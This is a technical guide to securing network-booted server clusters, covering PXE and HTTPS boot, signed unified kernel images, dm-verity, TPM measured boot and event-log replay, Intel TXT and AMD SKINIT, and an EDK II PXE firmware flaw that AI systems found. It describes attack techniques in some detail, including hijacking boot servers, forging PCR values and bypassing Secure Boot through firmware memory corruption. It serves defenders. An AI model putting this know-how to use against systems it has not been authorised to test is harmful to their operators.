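The old driver's signature remains valid after the update. If the update fixes a security hole, an attacker with root could bring the hole back by unloading the new module and loading the old one, because both fit the same kernel. To prevent this, the operator needs a new kernel build that rejects the old module, either because the kernel has a different version string or because it no longer contains the old signing certificate. The operator must also revoke the old kernel, or an attacker could boot it and load the old driver.

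## Starting nodes safely over the network

A laptop keeps the signed files described so far, from shim to the GPU driver, on its own disk, but nodes in a large cluster often load them over the network at every start. High-performance computing clusters can have hundreds or thousands of nodes that need the same operating system and configuration. Security Boulevard's *PixieFail Bugs in UEFI Open Source Implementation Threaten Computers* (2024) explains that these nodes are easier to manage if they all load both from central servers.

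Many clusters keep no operating system on the nodes. A "stateless" node loads its system into memory, or mounts it read-only from a storage server, and loses any changes when it restarts. The operator can update the cluster by replacing one image. A restart also removes an intruder's changes to the operating system, but not to the firmware or the cache drives. But the cluster depends on its boot servers. If 1,000 nodes each fetch a 5 GB image over one server's 100-gigabit connection, the transfers take at least 400 seconds.

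### PXE step by step

The usual method is the Preboot Execution Environment (PXE), for which the UEFI firmware has its own network software.

1. The firmware broadcasts a DHCP request, the ordinary request for a network address, and adds that it is a PXE client.
2. A DHCP server replies with an address. The same server, or a second one for booting only, names a boot server and a file.
3. The firmware downloads the file with the Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP), which has no encryption and no way to authenticate either side.
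4. With Secure Boot on, the firmware checks the file, generally shim on Linux, before running it.
5. Shim downloads GRUB, which downloads its configuration, the kernel and the initial file system. The usual signature checks apply to GRUB and the kernel.
6. Scripts in the initial file system download or mount the root image, which contains the rest of the operating system.

None of the first three steps authenticates the machines involved. Any machine on the same network segment can answer the DHCP request and specify which boot server the node uses, and the node checks only whether the file it receives has an acceptable signature. The boot server can't verify the node's identity either, because it receives only a network card's address, which any machine can imitate.

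TFTP is also slow because, in its basic form, the sender waits for an acknowledgement after every block. A 1 GB file in blocks of 1,468 bytes needs about 680,000 round trips, which take more than two minutes at 0.2 milliseconds each.

### HTTPS boot and iPXE

Newer firmware can download the boot file from a web address instead. With HTTPS, it checks the server's certificate against authorities that an administrator has enrolled in the firmware. The address may still come from an unauthenticated DHCP reply, so an attacker can send the node to another server, but that server also needs a certificate from an enrolled authority. A private authority that issues certificates only to boot servers is therefore safer than a public one, which would issue the attacker a certificate for a domain they own. The firmware must also refuse plain HTTP.

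iPXE is an open-source boot program that supports HTTPS and scripts. A node often obtains it through PXE, in which case the first three steps are as exposed as before. Once iPXE is running, a script built into it can fix the server's address and the accepted authorities.

| Method | Does the node authenticate the server? | Does the server authenticate the node? |
|---|---|---|
| PXE | No | No |
| HTTPS boot | Yes, by its certificate | Usually not |
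| iPXE with HTTPS | Yes, once iPXE is running | Only with a client certificate |

A client certificate embedded in iPXE offers little protection if every node downloads the same iPXE binary, because an intruder on the network can download it too and extract the private key.

If an attacker takes over the boot server, nodes will still trust it over HTTPS because it has a valid certificate. Signing the boot files helps in this case, as long as the signing key is on another machine.

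### What a signed boot loader leaves open

Suppose an attacker controls the boot server but has no signing key. They can leave shim, GRUB and the kernel alone and change the other files:

- The kernel command line tells Linux where to find the root image and which program to start first, so the attacker can point it to a different image.
- The initial file system contains scripts that run with full privileges before anything else on the node.
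- The root image contains the job launcher and the monitoring tools, and the attacker can replace either.

Secure Boot is still on, the kernel is genuine and the signed GPU driver loads. A training job would probably run normally while the attacker, who has root, copies the weights.

A unified kernel image (UKI) closes the first two gaps. It combines the kernel, the initial file system, the command line and a small program that starts them in one file, and one signature covers the whole file. The build system has to assemble the initial file system before signing, which suits a cluster of similar machines. If Secure Boot is on and the UKI contains a command line, the widely used starter program from systemd ignores any command line passed from outside. If the UKI contains none, the program accepts the outside one, so the operator should always include a command line in the UKI.

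The root image could go inside the UKI as well, but the firmware would then have to load several gigabytes. Operators can instead keep the image separate and put its hash in the UKI. A node that copies the whole image into memory can hash it once before use.

A node that reads the image from a storage server must check every read, because the server could change the image later. Linux's dm-verity does this with a tree of hashes. An 8 GiB image has 2,097,152 blocks of 4 KiB. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block, and the hashes of the whole image fill 16,384 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 128 more, and the hashes of those 128 fill a single block at the top. The hash of the top block is the "root hash" in the UKI. The tree adds about 0.8% to the image's size. When the node reads a block, the kernel checks it against the tree and returns an error if it doesn't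 match.

The UKI's signature now indirectly covers the entire operating system, but an old UKI is still valid, so a node can still boot it with its old root image. The operator has to revoke outdated UKIs or have the verifier reject them.

The images must contain no secrets. Signing does not encrypt them, and a PXE server sends them to any machine that requests them, so anyone on the provisioning network can read an access token or private key stored in the root image. A stateless node also has no private disk to keep credentials on, so it needs new ones each time it starts. The operator should issue them only after attestation, as Bolted does with its "airlock" network, because until then the operator can tell the node from an impostor only by its network card address.

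### PixieFail and a flaw from 2008

The firmware's network software handles data from unknown machines before it has checked any signature. In January 2024, Quarkslab's *PixieFail* reported nine vulnerabilities in the network package (NetworkPkg) of TianoCore's EDK II code base. Quarkslab found them during what it called a cursory inspection. Some could let an attacker on the local network run code without logging in, though CERT/CC noted that an attack requires PXE boot to be enabled.

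A more serious flaw in the same package, CVE-2026-97631, became public in October 2026. During a PXE boot, the firmware saves incoming ICMP errors, routine messages that report delivery problems, in a 504-byte field. According to *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026), the code miscalculates both how much of an oversized message to copy and where to put each piece, so the message overwrites other firmware memory. Maintainers revised the code four times without noticing the flaw, and the auditors and automated testing projects that examined the code also missed it.

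The mistake dates from April 2008. Early reports called it 16 years old because they counted from November 2010, when it entered the IPv6 code, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). NetworkPkg has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it the most urgent of its unmaintained packages.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models, and later published an analysis under the name PXEcute. Before an engineer sees a possible flaw, the system cross-checks it and tests whether an attacker could reach it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a second discovery in early September, by an unreleased research model working from the source code alone. The model also wrote a fix, which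 Anthropic's researchers checked before sending it to the maintainers.

Kershaw (2026) reports in *This Week In Security* that the finders had planned to wait until January to publish, but the firmware company AMI posted the fix in a public code submission. TianoCore merged the fix on 15 October and published an advisory on 22 October that lists the severity as 9.5 out of 10. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), TianoCore's maintainers now argue that secrecy gains little when someone else's AI can easily find the same bug. If they are right, more firmware flaws will probably become public before server makers have an update ready.

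Google also built a working attack in its laboratory. The attack code repaired the corrupted memory to keep the machine from crashing, then altered the firmware's signature checks in memory. The machine then started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

### How exposed a cluster is

The attacker must reach the node while it is booting over the network, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) lists both IPv4 and IPv6 as ways in, so turning off IPv6 is not enough. An attack is certain to cause a crash, which is serious if it keeps a whole cluster from restarting. Running code also requires knowing the exact firmware build, but this is a weak obstacle in a cluster, because an intruder with root on one node can read its firmware version, and hundreds of other nodes probably have the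 same one.

Red Hat considers machines that boot from a local disk safe from this attack. That depends on the boot order. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) points out that many servers try the network first at every power-on. By early December there were no reports of real attacks. ThreatRoundup counted three GitHub repositories said to contain exploit code, though it warns that fakes are common.

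The fix for a physical server comes in the server maker's BIOS update. These were the known fixes in early December 2026, according to ThreatRoundup:

| Supplier | Status |
|---|---|
| HPE | Fixed BIOS for ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12, Synergy, Apollo and Alletra, dated 11 to 13 November |
| Supermicro | Fixed BIOS for individual models; for many older boards only on request |
| AMD | Refers customers to their hardware maker |
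| Microsoft's Project Mu, a variant of EDK II | Fixed in its release branches on 26 October |
| Debian and Ubuntu, firmware for virtual machines | No fix in Debian's stable release; Ubuntu still evaluating |

In *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot*, Reyes (2026) could confirm fixed server firmware only from HPE. Dell is one of the companies working with Anthropic on the repair, but Dell and Lenovo customers still need to ask about each model. The upstream documents are unreliable, since Reyes found that TianoCore's advisory still described the flaw as unpatched after the corrected release was out, and that the release notes did not mention it.

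Anthropic expects critical UEFI fixes to take 6 to 12 months or more to reach machines in use, which for many servers means April to October 2027, counting from the advisory. According to Kershaw, the security researcher HD Moore expects the flaw to survive indefinitely on machines that no longer receive updates.

### What the TPM would record

The following is an inference from how measured boot works, not a reported test. By the time the node starts PXE, the firmware has already measured itself and the Secure Boot settings. The attack changes the copy of the firmware in memory, not the one in flash.

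| Register | What it normally records | After an attack like Google's |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | The firmware's code | The usual value, which identifies a vulnerable build |
| PCR 4 | The boot programs | The unsigned program's hash, unless the attacker prevents it |
| PCR 7 | Secure Boot settings, and the certificates that approved each boot program | Secure Boot "on", perhaps without the usual certificate |

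An attacker who disables only the signature check would probably leave these traces in PCR 4 and PCR 7, and a verifier that compares both with reference values would reject the node. A more careful attacker who also controls the measuring code could leave out their own program and record the hashes of the approved one, since PCR 4 doesn't yet contain the boot loader's hash. The TPM would then sign a fresh, genuine quote for a boot that never happened. The attacker could also obtain any secret that depends only on these values, which may be what Moore meant when he said the flaw could break disk encryption.

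PCR 0 was complete before the attack began, so a verifier can still use it to refuse unpatched firmware, as with LogoFAIL. The other reliable evidence is network traffic outside the node, which a monitor can check for oversized ICMP errors sent to booting machines. Anthropic's model wrote detection rules as well as the fix.

### A provisioning design

A cluster that boots from the network could bring up each node as follows.

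1. Install the fixed BIOS through the BMC before connecting the node to the boot network. Allow network boot on one card only, and use HTTPS boot with PXE turned off if the firmware supports it. HTTPS boot has its own driver, so the node should not run the flawed PXE code, although the driver belongs to the same neglected package.
2. Give each node an isolated switch port from which it can reach the DHCP server, the boot server and the verifier, but no other node. Have the switch drop DHCP replies from every other port. ThreatRoundup advises filtering oversized ICMP errors rather than all ICMP, since networks need some of these messages to agree on packet sizes.
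3. Build the UKI and root image on a separate system, sign the UKI there, and give the boot server only the finished files.
4. Start the UKI, which contains no credentials. It verifies the root image and asks for attestation.
5. Have the verifier check the firmware version, the Secure Boot lists and the hash of the UKI. If they match, move the node to the cluster network, disconnect it from the boot network and issue short-lived credentials. Otherwise leave it isolated.

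Disconnecting running nodes matters because an intruder on one of them could otherwise attack its neighbours as they restart.

If a server's maker offers no fix, the operator can put the signed UKI on a small local disk and turn off network boot in the firmware. Linux then downloads the root image with its own network software, which receives security updates far more often than a BIOS does. The node remains stateless apart from this one file, whose signature the firmware checks at every start.

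Before the design goes into use, someone should try to break it on a spare node. If they change one byte of the root image or serve last year's UKI, the node should receive no credentials. If they supply a different command line or answer the DHCP request from a neighbouring port, it should have no effect on what the node boots.

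## Recording the boot in the TPM and reading the event log

In the provisioning design above, a node gets credentials only after a verifier has checked its firmware version, Secure Boot lists and UKI. The verifier reads the individual measurements in the event log and uses the TPM's registers to check that nobody has altered the log.

### The extend operation

To extend a PCR, software sends the TPM a measurement, usually the hash of a program or setting, and the TPM computes:

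PCR = H(PCR || measurement)

H is a hash function, the PCR on the right is the old value, and || joins two strings end to end. With SHA-256, the TPM appends the 32-byte measurement to the 32-byte old value and stores the 32-byte hash of the result, so one register can cover any number of measurements.

The following toy rule, which no TPM uses, shows the effect with small numbers:

new = (31 × old + m) mod 10007

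Here m is the measurement, and "mod 10007" means the remainder after dividing by 10007. Suppose the register starts at 0, and the firmware, boot loader and kernel have measurements 12, 45 and 7.

| Measurement | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31 × 0 + 12 | 12 |
| 45 | 31 × 12 + 45 | 417 |
| 7 | 31 × 417 + 7 = 12934 | 2927 |

The same measurements in the order 45, 12, 7 give 45, then 1407, then 3596, so the final value depends on their order as well as their contents.

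Suppose an attacker installs a boot loader whose measurement is 99. The register goes from 12 to 471 instead of 417. The attacker now controls the machine and wants the register to end at 2927. Under the toy rule, the attacker can easily do this by recording a further measurement of 8340, because 31 × 471 + 8340 = 22941, which leaves a remainder of 2927. With SHA-256, the attacker would have to find a measurement that produces a chosen hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

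The TPM also has no command that returns PCRs 0 to 15 to an earlier value. They reset only when the machine restarts, and then the first measurement again comes from the firmware or a component that runs before it.

### What each register contains

The Trusted Computing Group, which defines the TPM, assigns PCRs 0 to 7 to the firmware and leaves 8 to 15 to the operating system in its *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023). The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists how common Linux components use them. The table combines the two. IMA, listed under PCR 10, is Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which measures files as programs open or execute them.

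| PCR | Who extends it | What it records | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware, or a component that runs before it | Mainboard firmware code and version | A firmware update |
| 1 | Firmware, systemd | Firmware settings, boot entries, hardware details | New settings, a replaced processor or memory module |
| 2 | Firmware | Option ROMs, sometimes the cards' own firmware | A new, updated or moved card |
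| 3 | Firmware, card drivers | Settings of those cards | A new RAID layout, for example |
| 4 | Firmware, shim | Boot programs and boot attempts | A new boot loader or UKI, an attempt to boot from another device |
| 5 | Firmware, systemd's boot menu | Partition table, boot menu settings | Repartitioning a disk |
| 6 | Server maker | Whatever the maker chooses | Depends on the maker |
| 7 | Firmware, shim | Secure Boot state, the key lists, the certificates used, SBAT data | A key or revocation update, a program with a different signer |
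| 8 | GRUB | GRUB's commands, the kernel command line | A new GRUB configuration or command line |
| 9 | GRUB, Linux kernel | Files GRUB reads, including the kernel image; the initial file system | A new kernel or initial file system |
| 10 | IMA | Files in use | Different files, or the same files in another order |
| 11 | systemd | The parts of a UKI, the stages of start-up | A new UKI, the next stage of start-up |
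| 12 | systemd | A command line from outside the UKI, credentials, add-ons | A change to any of these |
| 13 | systemd | System extension images | A new extension |
| 14 | Shim | Machine Owner Keys | Adding or removing a key |
| 15 | systemd | Machine ID, root file system, disk key | A different machine ID, file system or disk key |

Any program can reset the debugging register, PCR 16, and the application register, PCR 23, so neither is much use for checking the boot. PCRs 17 to 22 are for the restarted measurement covered in the next section. Older guides can mislead. For example, strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces a table from before UEFI in which PCR 7 was for the manufacturer's use.

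The boot method determines which PCR holds a measurement. A node that boots through GRUB has its kernel command line measured into PCR 8. If the node starts a UKI directly, PCR 8 stays at zero and the built-in command line is measured into PCR 11. A verifier policy copied from a GRUB cluster would therefore check the wrong PCR for the command line on these UKI nodes.

The value of PCR 11 also changes during start-up because, according to systemd's documentation, systemd extends the register with strings such as "enter-initrd", "leave-initrd", "sysinit" and "ready" at successive stages. A node that requests attestation from its initial file system will therefore report a different value than it would an hour later. The build system can compute the expected value of the static part of PCR 11 before any node starts the new image.

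Some registers have different values on identical servers. The Trusted Computing Group forbids serial numbers in PCR 1 so that a fleet can have one expected value, but the UAPI Group finds that the register typically contains them. The firmware must also measure its boot entries in PCR 1, and an entry for network boot normally includes the network card's hardware address. PCR 5 had a similar problem because older versions of the specification included the unique identifiers of disk partitions in it. For these registers, a verifier has to judge the individual log entries instead of the final value.

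The specification only recommends that the server's firmware measure the firmware on GPUs and network cards, although a later version may require it. If it does, it records the measurements of the card's code in PCR 2 and those of its configuration in PCR 3. Both can become out of date on a running node, since an administrator may update a card's firmware without restarting the server.

Newer versions of systemd also extend PCRs 0 to 7, 9 and 12 to 14 with the word "os-separator" when Linux services first gain access to the TPM. This protects machines whose firmware fails to mark the end of its own measurements, but it breaks the Trusted Computing Group's rule that operating systems should never use PCRs 0 to 7. By default, systemd makes its later measurements only on machines that started through its UKI program. On such a node, an operating system update can change all eight firmware registers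 even if the firmware stays the same.

Because 24 registers are too few, systemd can create more in the TPM's general storage. One of them records the root hash of each dm-verity image that the node activates, which would cover the root image in the provisioning design. Anyone with access to the TPM can delete and recreate this storage, so systemd records each extra register's identity in PCR 9 and permits the first write only from the initial file system. A normal quote omits these registers, so the verifier has to request a separate signed statement for them.

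### The event log and its replay

The firmware keeps the event log in ordinary memory because the TPM has too little space for it. Each entry identifies the register, the type of event and the hash, followed by some data that explains it. The Trusted Computing Group gives this example of an entry on a machine that uses both SHA-1 and SHA-256:

| Field | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 2 | 4 |
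| Event type | 4, meaning a separator | 4 |
| Number of hashes | 2 | 4 |
| SHA-1 identifier and hash | `9069ca78…` | 22 |
| SHA-256 identifier and hash | `df3f6198…` | 34 |
| Length of the data | 4 | 4 |
| Data | Four zero bytes | 4 |

The firmware adds a separator to each of PCRs 0 to 7 just before it tries to start a boot program. Without the separator, later software could add entries that look like the firmware's own. If the firmware fails to make an essential measurement, it must instead extend all eight PCRs with the hash of the value 1, so that none can match a normal boot.

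A verifier replays the log as follows.

1. It sets up simulated registers, nearly all of which start at zero. PCR 0 can start at 3 or 4 if a component that runs before the firmware initialised the TPM. The log contains a note of this, and a tool that ignores the note will reject an honest log.
2. It works through the entries in order and applies the extend rule with each hash. It skips entries that are only informational.
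3. It compares the results with the register values that the TPM has signed. If someone has added, deleted or altered a measurement, or changed the order within a register, the values will differ.
4. It compares the individual hashes with its reference values.

The last step must use the hashes because the descriptions can be false. The entry for a Secure Boot list contains the full list and the hash covers it, so the verifier can recompute the hash and then read the list. For a boot program, the hash covers the program file, but the entry's data contains only the file's location and size. An attacker could change the location in the log from a USB stick to the internal disk, and the replay would still succeed.

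A successful replay also does not show that the log lists everything that ran during boot. In the toy example, if nothing measured the boot loader, the log contains only 12 and 7, the register contains 31 × 12 + 7 = 379, and the replay matches. Replay does catch an attacker who deletes the boot loader's entry after it was measured, because the shortened log gives 379 while the register still contains 2927.

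In the mailing-list thread *Adventures with the UEFI shim*, a developer recalls that early signed releases of shim and GRUB measured nothing. GRUB gained its measurements in version 2.04. Windows also leaves PCRs 8 and 9 at zero because it uses 11 to 14. An attacker could therefore start one of these systems and fill the two empty registers with the measurements of an approved Linux boot. The firmware would still have recorded the unexpected boot loader in PCR 4, so a verifier should never accept PCRs 8 and 9 on their own.

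A verifier can partly guard against omissions by listing the entries that must be present, such as all eight separators, the Secure Boot lists, one approved boot loader and one approved UKI. This catches a missing entry for the boot loader, but not a missing entry for a driver that nobody expected. The log also does not reliably record attacks that Secure Boot stopped, because the firmware need not measure a program it refuses to load.

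PCR 4 can contain several boot attempts, for instance when a node tries the network, fails and starts from its disk. The specification warns against ignoring the failed attempts, because malicious code that runs first can add entries that make it look as if it never ran.

### SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks

A TPM can keep a separate set of PCRs, called a bank, for each hash algorithm. Many support SHA-1 and SHA-256 at the same time. SHA-1 is obsolete because researchers can construct two files with the same SHA-1 hash, so verifiers should use SHA-256. The firmware has to extend every active bank because a measurement in one has no effect on the others.

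According to Google's *CVE-2021-42299*, firmware up to version 3.11.2550 on Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 tablet extended the SHA-1 bank but not the SHA-256 bank when both were active. PCRs 0 to 7 in the SHA-256 bank were still zero after Linux had started. An attacker could start an unmeasured system, extend the empty registers with the measurements of a healthy Windows machine, and request a quote, which the TPM would genuinely sign. Google used this attack to obtain a false health certificate from Microsoft's attestation service.

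The flaw became public in October 2021. *CVE-2021-42299* (2021), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as medium, at 5.6 out of 10, which seems low for a service that releases valuable secrets to any machine that passes.

The operator should start one server of each model normally and read every active bank. If PCRs 0 to 7 are all zero in any bank, the firmware has this fault. Checking the values at the verifier is not enough, because by then the attacker has filled the empty registers. A verifier can also request signed values from all active banks and replay the log against each. In the Surface case, the SHA-1 bank still held the measurements of the real boot, so this would have exposed the false log.

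A PCR value can also show that the firmware measured nothing but a separator. In Google's listing, PCRs 1, 2, 3 and 6 of the SHA-1 bank all contain `b2a83b0e…`, the result of extending a zero register with one separator. The SHA-256 equivalent begins `3d458cfe`. If PCR 2 has either value on a server with network cards and GPUs, the firmware has measured no option ROMs, and the operator should find out why.

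### TPMSpy: comparing the log with what the TPM received

The event log is the machine's own record of what it sent to the TPM. For TPMSpy, Lacko and Švenda made a second, separate record. They ran Linux in virtual machines under QEMU, a program that emulates computers, with a software TPM in a separate process. TPMSpy sits on the local connection that carries TPM commands from QEMU to that process, forwards every message and saves a copy. The operating system inside the virtual machine needs no changes and cannot interfere with the recording.

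The tests covered systemd versions 245 to 258, released from 2020 to 2025. They included 1,000 boots for each version available on NixOS, a Linux distribution that makes it easy to rebuild old software exactly, and compared the values and their order. The study also examined Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11.

The captured commands agreed with the platform's event log, except that the log lacked two groups of measurements. IMA keeps its own log because it can produce hundreds of entries and the firmware may reserve as little as 64 KB for the platform log. Since version 255, systemd's later services have recorded their measurements in `/run/log/systemd/tpm2-measure.log`; before that, they recorded them only in the general system journal. A verifier that collects only the platform log cannot account for the values of PCR 10 and PCR 15, or for the later measurements in PCR 11.

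Use of the registers varied so much that the researchers found no common pattern. Systemd 251 moved its measurement of the command line from PCR 8 to PCR 12. Systemd's boot menu had made that measurement since 2016, but the documentation did not mention it until 2021. Fedora and Ubuntu normally start through shim and GRUB, so they use PCRs 8 and 14, whereas the NixOS machines with systemd 251 or later recorded the command line in PCR 12. An expected value from one distribution therefore can't be used on another, and even a minor upgrade may require new values.

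With a UKI on Fedora 43, the researchers expected measurements of the file system and, in PCR 12, of the command line, but neither appeared. The missing command line measurement may not be a fault, since PCR 11 already covers a command line inside the UKI, according to systemd's documentation. A third measurement, of the disk key in PCR 15, appeared only after they added a kernel option.

Lacko and Švenda conclude that these inconsistencies prevent reliable attestation on the affected systems. That seems too strong for current versions, because a verifier can also collect and replay the extra logs. The conclusion is fair for a verifier that does not account for those logs.

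TPMSpy is free software and adds no noticeable delay, so an operator could test each new node image with it before a rollout and see which PCRs change. The results for PCRs 0 to 7 would describe the virtual machine's firmware, not the server's. TPMSpy also cannot detect a component that nothing measured, because no command reaches the TPM.

### Diagnosing a changed register on a node

Suppose a technician replaces a network card, and the verifier then rejects the node because PCRs 1, 2 and 7 have changed.

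1. **Save the evidence before restarting.** Keep the node isolated. Linux holds the logs in memory, and the next boot replaces them. Copy the platform log from `/sys/kernel/security/tpm0/binary_bios_measurements`, systemd's log, and IMA's log from `/sys/kernel/security/ima/`. Record the registers with `tpm2_pcrread`, and obtain a signed quote as well, since an intruder with root could falsify the command's output.
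2. **Find something to compare with.** The node's own log from its last good boot is best. A log from a healthy node of the same model also works, but it will contain that node's serial numbers and card addresses.
3. **Replay the log on another machine.** The command `tpm2_eventlog` prints the entries and then the register values that they produce. If these do not match the quote, check the bank, the starting value of PCR 0 and the separate systemd log. If none of them accounts for the difference, treat the log as altered.
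4. **Compare the entries one by one.** A single new measurement changes the register's final value completely, but the other entries in the log stay the same. A text comparison of the two `tpm2_eventlog` outputs should narrow the change down to a few lines.
5. **Match each new hash to a file or setting.** For a boot program, `sha256sum` gives the wrong answer because the firmware leaves the signature out of its calculation. `pesign --hash --in=shimx64.efi` leaves it out too.
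6. **Restart the node and repeat the comparison.** Apart from IMA's register, the values should be the same each time if nothing has changed. If they are not, the cause is probably faulty firmware or an unreliable boot device.

In this case the log should show three changes. PCR 1 has a boot entry with the new card's address, and PCR 2 has the hash of its option ROM. PCR 7 has the same four key lists as before, but also an extra entry for Microsoft's 2023 option ROM certificate. The firmware records each certificate on first use during a boot, and the old card's ROM had a different signer. The operator should still compare the ROM's hash with that of another card of the same model and firmware version. A new boot program in PCR 4 would need a separate explanation, because replacing a card does not change the boot loader.

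Other common patterns are:

| What the comparison shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| PCRs 0 to 7 have changed, but the firmware's log entries have not | An update to systemd that adds its own separator |
| Separators with the value 1 | The firmware failed to make a measurement |
| "Entering ROM Based Setup" in PCR 1 | Someone opened the firmware settings |
| "Chassis Intrusion" in PCR 1 | Someone opened the case |
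| The same hashes in a different order in PCR 2 | Someone moved a card to another slot |
| An extra boot attempt in PCR 4 | The node tried another device first |
| Only the dbx entry differs in PCR 7 | A revocation update |
| "UEFI Debug Mode" in PCR 7 | Someone enabled a firmware debugger |
| A different PCR 11 with the same UKI | The node sent its quote at another stage of start-up |

If the change matches a maintenance record and the new hash comes from a known file, the operator can add the hash to the verifier's reference values. An unexplained change in PCR 0 or PCR 4 is more serious, because someone may have altered the firmware or the boot loader. That node should stay isolated until someone reinstalls its firmware through a path that the node does not control.

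## Restarting the measurement after the firmware has run: Intel TXT and AMD SKINIT

In ordinary measured boot, an attacker who takes over the firmware, for example through the 2008 PXE flaw, can forge later measurements. On a typical server, the code that could forge them includes tens of megabytes of firmware, plus option ROMs and boot loaders, and updates change it often.

A dynamic root of trust for measurement (DRTM) starts a new chain of measurements after the firmware and boot loader have run. A processor instruction interrupts normal execution, resets a separate group of TPM registers (PCRs 17 to 22), and begins measuring again from a small, known piece of code. Intel calls its version Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), and AMD's is named after its instruction, SKINIT. An attacker who controls the firmware can still skip the launch or start a different kernel, but then PCR 17 will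 not have the value the verifier expects.

### An Intel TXT launch

Intel (2025) calls the kernel or hypervisor that TXT starts the "measured launched environment". On a Linux node, the launch works as follows.

1. The boot loader places the kernel in memory along with SINIT, a module that Intel signs for particular chipsets. Server firmware usually includes a suitable copy.
2. The boot loader halts all processor cores except one, which executes the SENTER instruction. According to Intel's *GETSEC[SENTER]*, the instruction keeps the other processors from accessing memory and devices. It also holds back interrupts.
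3. The processor loads SINIT into its own internal memory and checks Intel's signature. The TPM resets the dynamic PCRs to zero and extends PCR 17 with SINIT's hash.
4. SINIT checks the hardware configuration and confirms that the kernel is in memory that devices cannot access. Otherwise a network card or GPU could change the kernel after SINIT had hashed it.
5. SINIT applies the owner's launch policy, if there is one, which can restrict the launch to approved kernels. It extends PCR 17 with the kernel's hash and starts the kernel.
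6. The kernel checks the memory map and other settings left by earlier software, since an attacker may have altered them. It then wakes the other cores.

Linux continues the chain by measuring its configuration and initial file system, according to the kernel patch *[RFC PATCH v2 5/9] x86*. The GPU driver loads later and still needs a signature check.

PCR 17 contains the hash of each component, while PCR 18 mainly identifies who signed them. PCR 18 can therefore stay the same after an update, but a verifier that checks only this register could accept an outdated component. Older guides describe a layout with the kernel's hash in PCR 18, which Intel no longer supports.

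PCR 17 also depends on the firmware. On Intel platforms since 2017, it covers an early part of the BIOS and the signatures on the Boot Guard manifests. A BIOS update may also replace SINIT. Operators who adopt TXT will therefore probably still need new reference values after BIOS updates.

### An AMD SKINIT launch

SKINIT starts a program called the secure loader from a 64 KB area of memory, the secure loader block. On recent EPYC servers, AMD's security processor does much of the remaining work. AMD's *Dynamic Root of Trust Measurement (DRTM) Service Integration Guide* (2024) describes these steps:

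1. Software on the main processor asks the security processor to protect the memory needed for the launch from devices.
2. SKINIT reinitialises the main processor, sends the secure loader to the TPM for hashing into PCR 17, and starts it.
3. The security processor checks the loader's signature, hashes the loader itself and compares the result with PCR 17.
4. If either check fails, the security processor spoils PCRs 18 to 20 by extending them with a fixed value, and refuses to continue the launch. Otherwise it records its firmware's security patch level and whether memory encryption is on.
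5. The loader tells the security processor where the kernel is. The security processor confirms that the kernel is in protected memory and extends both PCR 17 and PCR 18 with its hash.

The launched image can be at most 64 MB. A unified kernel image with a large initial file system may exceed this, in which case the kernel would have to measure the file system separately.

The AMD patches for Linux, *[RFC PATCH 0/9] x86*, state that this service was available by the end of 2024 on EPYC Milan and Genoa processors with suitable firmware. Without the service, Linux uses a simpler procedure that leaves more of the work to the secure loader.

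### TPM localities

The TPM must distinguish a real launch from a program that imitates one. It uses "locality", a number from 0 to 4 that indicates where a command came from. Each locality has its own range of addresses, and the hardware restricts what can use the higher ones.

| Locality | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary software | Ordinary software and firmware |
| 1 | Trusted operating system | Trusted operating system or hypervisor |
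| 2 | The launched kernel or hypervisor | Secure loader, launched kernel or hypervisor |
| 3 | Signed launch module | Security processor |
| 4 | TXT hardware | The SKINIT instruction |

The command sequence that resets PCR 17 and starts a new measurement must come from locality 4, which software cannot use even with root access. This restriction depends on the processor and chipset, so it may not stop someone who connects their own hardware to a separate TPM chip.

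The starting value provides a second safeguard. Every bit in the dynamic PCRs is 1 at power-on, and a launch sets them all to 0, so extending PCR 17 with the right hashes is not enough to imitate a launch. In the toy rule from the previous section, the equivalent of all ones is 10006. If SINIT has measurement 12 and the kernel 7, a real launch takes the register from 0 to 12 and then to 379. Without a launch, the same measurements take it from 10006 to 9988 and then to 9425.

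### What the launch still trusts

The new chain depends on much less code. AMD's secure loader fits in 64 KB, and Intel reserves 320 KB for SINIT on its latest processors. But the operator still has to trust the processor and its microcode, the TPM, the signed launch module and, on AMD machines, the security processor. An attacker who runs code on the security processor, as Shen and Qin did on a Milan-generation EPYC, could presumably falsify the launch too.

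The largest remaining risk is System Management Mode (SMM), a processor mode for firmware tasks such as power management and temperature control. A system management interrupt (SMI) suspends the operating system and runs the firmware's SMM code, which normally has access to all memory. The launch briefly blocks SMIs, but the kernel has to allow them again because, according to Intel, most systems soon malfunction without them. The old SMM code then runs alongside the newly measured kernel.

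The kernel may also call the firmware through UEFI runtime services, for example to change a Secure Boot list. In a discussion of the Linux patches, the kernel developer Biesheuvel (2026), in *[PATCH v15 00/28] x86* noticed that these services still ran with full kernel privileges after a launch, and suggested disabling them by default. Disabling them would remove a lot of firmware code from the running system, but the operator would have to restart without DRTM to install a dbx update from Linux.

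DRTM also does not measure the firmware on the BMC, GPUs or network cards. A forged Supermicro BMC image would change neither PCR 17 nor PCR 0.

### Published attacks on TXT

*Attacking Intel® Trusted Execution Technology* (Wojtczuk and Rutkowska, 2009) demonstrated the SMM problem against the Xen hypervisor. The attack first used a firmware bug to alter the SMM code. TXT then launched a genuine copy of Xen and measured it correctly, but the altered SMM code could afterwards change Xen in memory while the TPM still contained the approved values.

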